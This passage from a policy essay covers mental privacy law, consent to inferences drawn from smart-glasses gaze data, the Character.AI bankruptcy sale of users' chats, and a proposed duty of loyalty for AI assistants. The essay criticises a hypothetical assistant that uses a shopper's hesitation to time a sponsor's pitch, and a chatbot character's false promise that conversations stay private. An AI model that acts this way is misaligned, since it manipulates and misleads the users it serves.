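Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed a human right to mental privacy in 2017, mainly with brain recordings in mind. In *Beyond neural data* (2024), Patrick Magee, Ienca and Nita Farahany argued that how much protection data gets should not depend on its source. They used the term "cognitive biometric data" for neural and other bodily measurements, including eye tracking, from which a company can infer what someone thinks, feels or wants. On this view, a law that protects a brain signal showing interest in a product should also protect a gaze pattern showing the same interest.

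It is hard to decide which data a law on mental privacy should cover. People's typing, walking and shopping lists also support guesses about their minds, and a category that included all of these would be hard to distinguish from personal data in general. In *The Battle for Your Brain* (2023), Farahany treats mental privacy as a right that other interests can sometimes outweigh, but freedom of thought as absolute. A law could also regulate particular uses of data instead of types of data, for example by allowing a device to use gaze to select a menu item but not to time an advertisement.

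Two newer texts have a broader scope, but neither binds operators. The proposed MIND Act, which three US senators introduced in September 2025, would have the Federal Trade Commission study neural data and related data such as eye-tracking patterns. It would mainly produce a report and recommendations, and it will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027. UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It covers neural data and other data that can reveal mental states, but governments decide how to act on it.

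### Agreeing to inferences nobody can foresee

Many of these rules let an operator proceed once the wearer agrees. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that Meta needed consent to personalise advertisements with data from outside its social network. An operator using recordings from glasses might well need consent too. Consent can also affect whether an influence is manipulative. In one of the European Commission's examples, a language course may use subliminal techniques if learners know about them and freely agree.

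A wearer can easily understand a request to use her gaze to work out what "this" refers to, but agreeing to everything the recording might reveal is much harder. A model built in 2030 could reveal information in a 2026 recording that the operator could not have listed on the consent form. The wearer also can't hold back the revealing parts, because she doesn't choose most of her eye movements.

Refusing gaze recording may not protect a wearer. If enough other people agree to it, an operator can train a model like ARGaze on their data, then use the model to estimate the wearer's gaze from her video.

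People often consent to inferences they can't foresee, and this is reasonable if they can foresee how the inferences will be used. A patient sees a doctor because she doesn't know what her symptoms mean, so she can't predict the diagnosis. Her consent is still reasonable because the doctor may use the diagnosis only for certain purposes, chiefly her care.

An operator could ask for consent to a limited use, such as using gaze data only to answer the wearer's questions and deleting it within an hour. Permission to "personalise and improve our services" sets no comparable limit. Even a clear limit gives the wearer little protection if the operator can pass the records to a company that never agreed to respect it.

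### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI, a service on which people chat with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. On 2 December it announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the auction for its platform with a bid of over $32 million. User information will move with the platform, so people will keep their accounts and chat histories, but data from under-18s' accounts will not be transferred (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The court has yet to approve the sale, and a hearing is due on 7 and 8 December.

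Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that the records include conversations with "therapist" characters about self-harm and eating disorders, as well as risk scores that the company gave to users it had flagged. The buyer would therefore receive inferences about people as well as their words. One of these characters promised testers that "anything you share here stays just between you and me", according to Jones (2026) in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*.

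The sale includes more than 21 million US accounts, about a tenth of them belonging to minors. The winning bid works out to less than $2 per adult US account, and it also covers the brand, the apps and the AI models.

Forty-two attorneys general objected to the proposed sale before the auction. They said the company's privacy policy ruled out selling personal information for money, and that the deal would not require the buyer to follow that policy or honour requests to delete data. The company's standard contract for bidders contained none of the nine conditions that 39 states and Washington, D.C. had set for protecting users (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). The court could still add conditions when it rules on the sale.

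Character.AI argues that its policy already permits it to transfer users' chats to the new owner, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). It also denies that it is selling to a data buyer, because the new owner intends to keep the service running. Keeping it running matters to users who would hate to lose years of conversations, but the company could have asked each of them whether to transfer or delete their history. The judge encouraged the company to consider an independent privacy ombudsman but did not require one.

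If a company that operates smart glasses went bankrupt, its records might be sold. They might show what a wearer looked at, when she hesitated and which remarks changed her mind, and a buyer could use them to train a more persuasive sales assistant. In the EU, the buyer would need its own lawful basis under the GDPR to use them. Deleting the records before a bankruptcy protects wearers more reliably, because deleted records can't be sold.

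### A duty of loyalty

Some legal scholars want to require companies to act in their users' interests, whatever the users have agreed to. Jack Balkin has compared online companies to doctors and lawyers, who know a lot about their clients and may not use that knowledge against them. In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed a rule against designing products or processing data in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust a company with their information.

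An assistant under this duty could tell a hesitating shopper which oil fits the budget she set. It could not use her hesitation to time a sponsor's pitch, even if she had ticked a consent box and the purchase cost her only $6. Its operator also could not reward it in training for sales that didn't serve her. The duty avoids the main problem with consent because it forbids using an inference against her even if nobody foresaw that inference.

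Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to Balkin's version in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They argued that directors already owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders, and that a business that depends on targeted advertising has interests fundamentally opposed to its users'. Lawmakers can answer the first objection, since companies must pursue profit within the law. The second is more serious because an operator that honored the duty might have to give up its most profitable business, whereas a doctor's income doesn't come mainly from drug advertisers. Khan and Pozen also feared that the idea would distract from stronger measures, such as limiting the size of dominant companies or banning some business models outright.

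"Best interests" is vague as well. A shopper who has resolved not to buy a cake still wants the cake, and an assistant that always held her to her resolution could become annoying. A narrower duty would require the assistant to follow the goals she has set, and would forbid the operator from letting its own or a sponsor's earnings affect what the assistant recommends or when it speaks. Operators could still sell labelled advertisements that did not use inferred hesitation. These would probably earn less, so some wearers might have to pay for an assistant that is now free.

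The narrower duty would also be easier to enforce than Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act. A regulator alleging manipulation under that article has to show distorted behaviour and significant harm, which is hard when timing changes so few choices. It could prove disloyalty by using the operator's training records to show that the assistant was rewarded for sponsored sales, without having to find a shopper who would have chosen the other bottle.
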